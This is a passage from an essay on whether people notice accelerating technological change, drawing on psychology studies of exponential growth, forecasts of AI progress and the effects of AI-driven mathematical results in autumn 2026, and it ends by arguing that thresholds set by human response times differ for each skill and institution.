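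*Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) tested whether people understand how much difference it makes when a high growth rate falls to a low one. The participants were highly educated and knew that people tend to underestimate exponential growth, but they still vastly underestimated the difference. They did somewhat better when the question gave doubling times. The trouble is specific to curves. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people tried to extend the trend in a scatterplot, and they were accurate and largely unbiased when the trend was a straight line.

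These results do not fit Altman's remark that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. It looks that way on a chart, but to people who estimate growth by intuition, the future looks fairly flat too, so the steep part surprises them.

### The sense of normal moves

Another reason is that people compare the present with the recent past. The best data on how far back they look come from research on how people talk about the weather. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, collected more than two billion posts from Twitter users in the United States. For each county and week, they compared how often people mentioned the weather with how unusual the temperature was.

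People posted more when temperatures were unusual, but the effect faded if the same temperatures returned year after year. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather depends on what they experienced between about two and eight years earlier. Against that shifting baseline, temperatures hardly look abnormal at any time in the twenty-first century, even though climate models project a large total rise.

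Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures continued to make people more negative after they had stopped mentioning the weather, so they had not adapted to it. If the same is true of technology, Altman's observation that people are used to AI does not show that they find it manageable. Weather is only an analogy, though, and nobody has measured the baseline for technology in this way.

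People who judge technology against the recent past would notice hyperbolic growth more easily than exponential growth. Suppose they compare its power with what it was five years earlier. If that power doubles every two years, the ratio is always about 5.7. Growth would then feel the same in every decade, just as Kelly's chart looks the same at every date when divided by the present value. But on the hyperbola that begins 100 years before its singularity, the ratio is 1.1 in year 50, 1.5 in year 90 and 6 in year 99. Even people with short memories would notice that each five years brought more change than the last five, although most of the evidence would come near the end.

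### Forecasts lag behind

Professional forecasters use data and check their results, so they should be less vulnerable to both effects. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most were too slow:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
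| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
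| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, made some of the least accurate forecasts of AI progress, as did the general public. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

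Todd, who studies growth for a living, explains his mistakes partly by saying he did not fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This is the same error as in the psychology experiments, where people read proportional growth as a straight line. He had also seen that progress sped up in 2024 but didn't know whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is a sensible way to treat uncertain data, but it guarantees a forecast that is too slow whenever an acceleration turns out to be real.

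Forecasts of AI have not always lagged behind events. The enthusiasts Vinge described in 1993 had been decades too early. Todd's 18 months happened to follow a change of pace, and any period like that will make cautious forecasters look slow. Most of those forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

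### Mathematics and computer science in autumn 2026

Two academic fields offer a test of what people notice when their own work changes very fast. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In October the company released hundreds more results. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, after working with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that a month earlier Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had guessed that people and AI would prove it together around 2050.

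Wonders did become routine, and much faster than the two to eight years in the weather data. In a 25 November blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed Yupan Liu's AI-assisted proof of QIP(2) = PSPACE, a statement about what a quantum computer can verify by exchanging two messages with a more powerful machine. Aaronson thought the proof would have been one of the top results of 2025, but he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared.

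Yet mathematicians noticed that something was happening. Fifteen days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a professor at Haverford College published a guide for students, *Navigating the AI crisis* (Aougab, 2026). A month later, in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) invited colleagues to describe how they felt, because specific questions can make it easier to think about "something large and confusing". Hagen's phrase supports part of Kelly's argument, that people could see the change without yet knowing the new rules.

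The clearest evidence of how AI in mathematics affects people comes from a survey by three MIT doctoral students, *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026). They collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and all of them answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

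More than three-quarters of the young mathematicians surveyed said the speed of AI was draining their motivation, according to DeepTech. Among those who used AI in their research, over half disliked using it, but more than 60% were paying for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected academic posts to become harder to get.

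The survey is much better evidence that change felt fast than that the field is dying. Hardly anyone who found the past two months "impressive but manageable" would also say that those months had changed their choice of career. The critic Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, sees a dying field in these answers, but the questionnaire began as a small survey within one department and then spread from person to person, so worried people may have been more likely to answer it. Respondents who reported a lower chance of staying may also change their minds before they have to decide.

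Institutions noticed as well. On 1 October arXiv, the site where most mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, limited each person to two submissions a month. arXiv called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose further in October, to 42,152, *Times Higher Education* reported in November.

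STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its last two editions and 1,665 for 2027. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.

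These rules limit the number of papers because the supply of attention is hard to increase. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of computer code. The proof checker Lean has confirmed every step, but people don't yet understand it. The proof took about six weeks to produce, while someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it.

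Mathematics is unusual because computers can check its results, and AI has improved fastest where that is possible. The lack of any large effect on employment suggests that most people's working lives changed much less that autumn. A visitor to an ordinary office might well have agreed with Altman. People can experience a fast transition very differently in the same year, depending on how much of their work AI can do.

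### Human timescales as a threshold

The strongest case for a threshold that depends on people starts from the lengths of things people do. A degree takes about four years, a career about forty, and a new law often takes two years from proposal to enforcement. These lengths change slowly, while the doubling time of a technology can shrink. If an institution needs a time H to respond and the technology doubles every T, then by the time the response is ready, the technology has multiplied by

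2^(H/T)

The table applies this to three doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth during a two-year legislative process | Growth during a four-year degree | Share of the level at graduation that existed when the degree began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.07 times | 1.15 times | 87% |
| 2 years | 2 times | 4 times | 25% |
| 2 months | 4,096 times | about 17 million times | 0.000006% |

With a doubling time of 20 years, a student can learn the state of the art and graduate before it changes much, and legislators can write rules for machines they have seen. With a doubling time of two years, both have to plan ahead, but can still do so by extending a trend. With a doubling time of two months, laws would be written for machines thousands of times weaker than those in use when the laws take effect. Students could not choose a degree by looking at the jobs that exist, and people's tendency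 to underestimate exponential growth would make planning even less reliable.

Such a threshold requires only a falling doubling time, not infinite growth. If growth follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 100 years, each doubling takes half of the remaining time. The doubling time therefore drops below a forty-year career in year 20, a four-year degree in year 92 and a two-year legislative process in year 96. If growth instead jumped once from a slow rate to a fast one, the doubling time would drop below all three almost at once.

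The choice of progress measure affects the result more than the choice of institution. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days. At that rate, it grows about 2,300-fold during a degree and 48-fold during the passage of a law. US output per person, growing at 1.7% a year, rises by only 7% during a degree. People therefore passed the threshold some time ago as measured by METR's time horizon, but are still far from it as measured by output per person.

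Experience with computers suggests that the first measure can mislead. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power was doubling every year by 2005, so it grew 16-fold during a four-year degree. Universities went on teaching computer science, and graduates went on finding work, because most of what they had learned about algorithms and mathematics was still true. Keeping up depends on how quickly people's skills and rules lose their use, which can be much slower than the growth of the technology. The answers from young mathematicians are worrying because the value of the skill they describe seemed to be changing within months, in a profession whose training takes years.

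The lengths aren't completely fixed, either. Legislatures can pass emergency laws in days, arXiv changed its rules without waiting for anyone's approval, and universities could replace one long degree with several short courses. Childhood and pregnancy are much harder to shorten. AI could also help people keep up, for example by explaining a 17-million-line proof or drafting a law. But as Mowshowitz's chess example illustrates, at some point only the AI would be keeping up, and people would have to accept its results on trust.

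### Is a threshold that depends on people less real?

One answer is that the threshold is an effect of the observer's timescale. Longer-lived beings or faster-thinking machines would put the crossing at a different date. Nothing special happens to the technology when its doubling time equals the length of a degree, and the formula 2^(H/T) changes smoothly through that point. Someone has to choose how large a factor is too much, and they could as easily choose 10 as 2. With a four-year response, a limit of 2 means a doubling time of four years, and a limit of 10 means about 14 months. A threshold in this sense depends on institutions, so reforming them would move it.

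Many real thresholds depend on who meets them. Water two metres deep is dangerous for a person who can't swim but not for a strong swimmer. The danger is still real, and people on the bank can agree on where it begins for the non-swimmer, whichever units they use to measure the depth. Similarly, observers in 1900, 2026 and 2100 could all agree on the year in which a particular skill began to lose its value faster than people could learn it. They couldn't agree on the location of Kelly's wall of change, because each observer sees it in a different place.

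Both answers are partly correct. The point at which technology changes faster than people can respond has a date that doesn't depend on the observer, but that date differs for each skill and institution. It may have come in the autumn of 2026 for some mathematicians, and it may be decades away for a nurse or a plumber. Unlike the singular date of a fixed equation, these dates can also change if people shorten the time they need to respond or slow the technology down.
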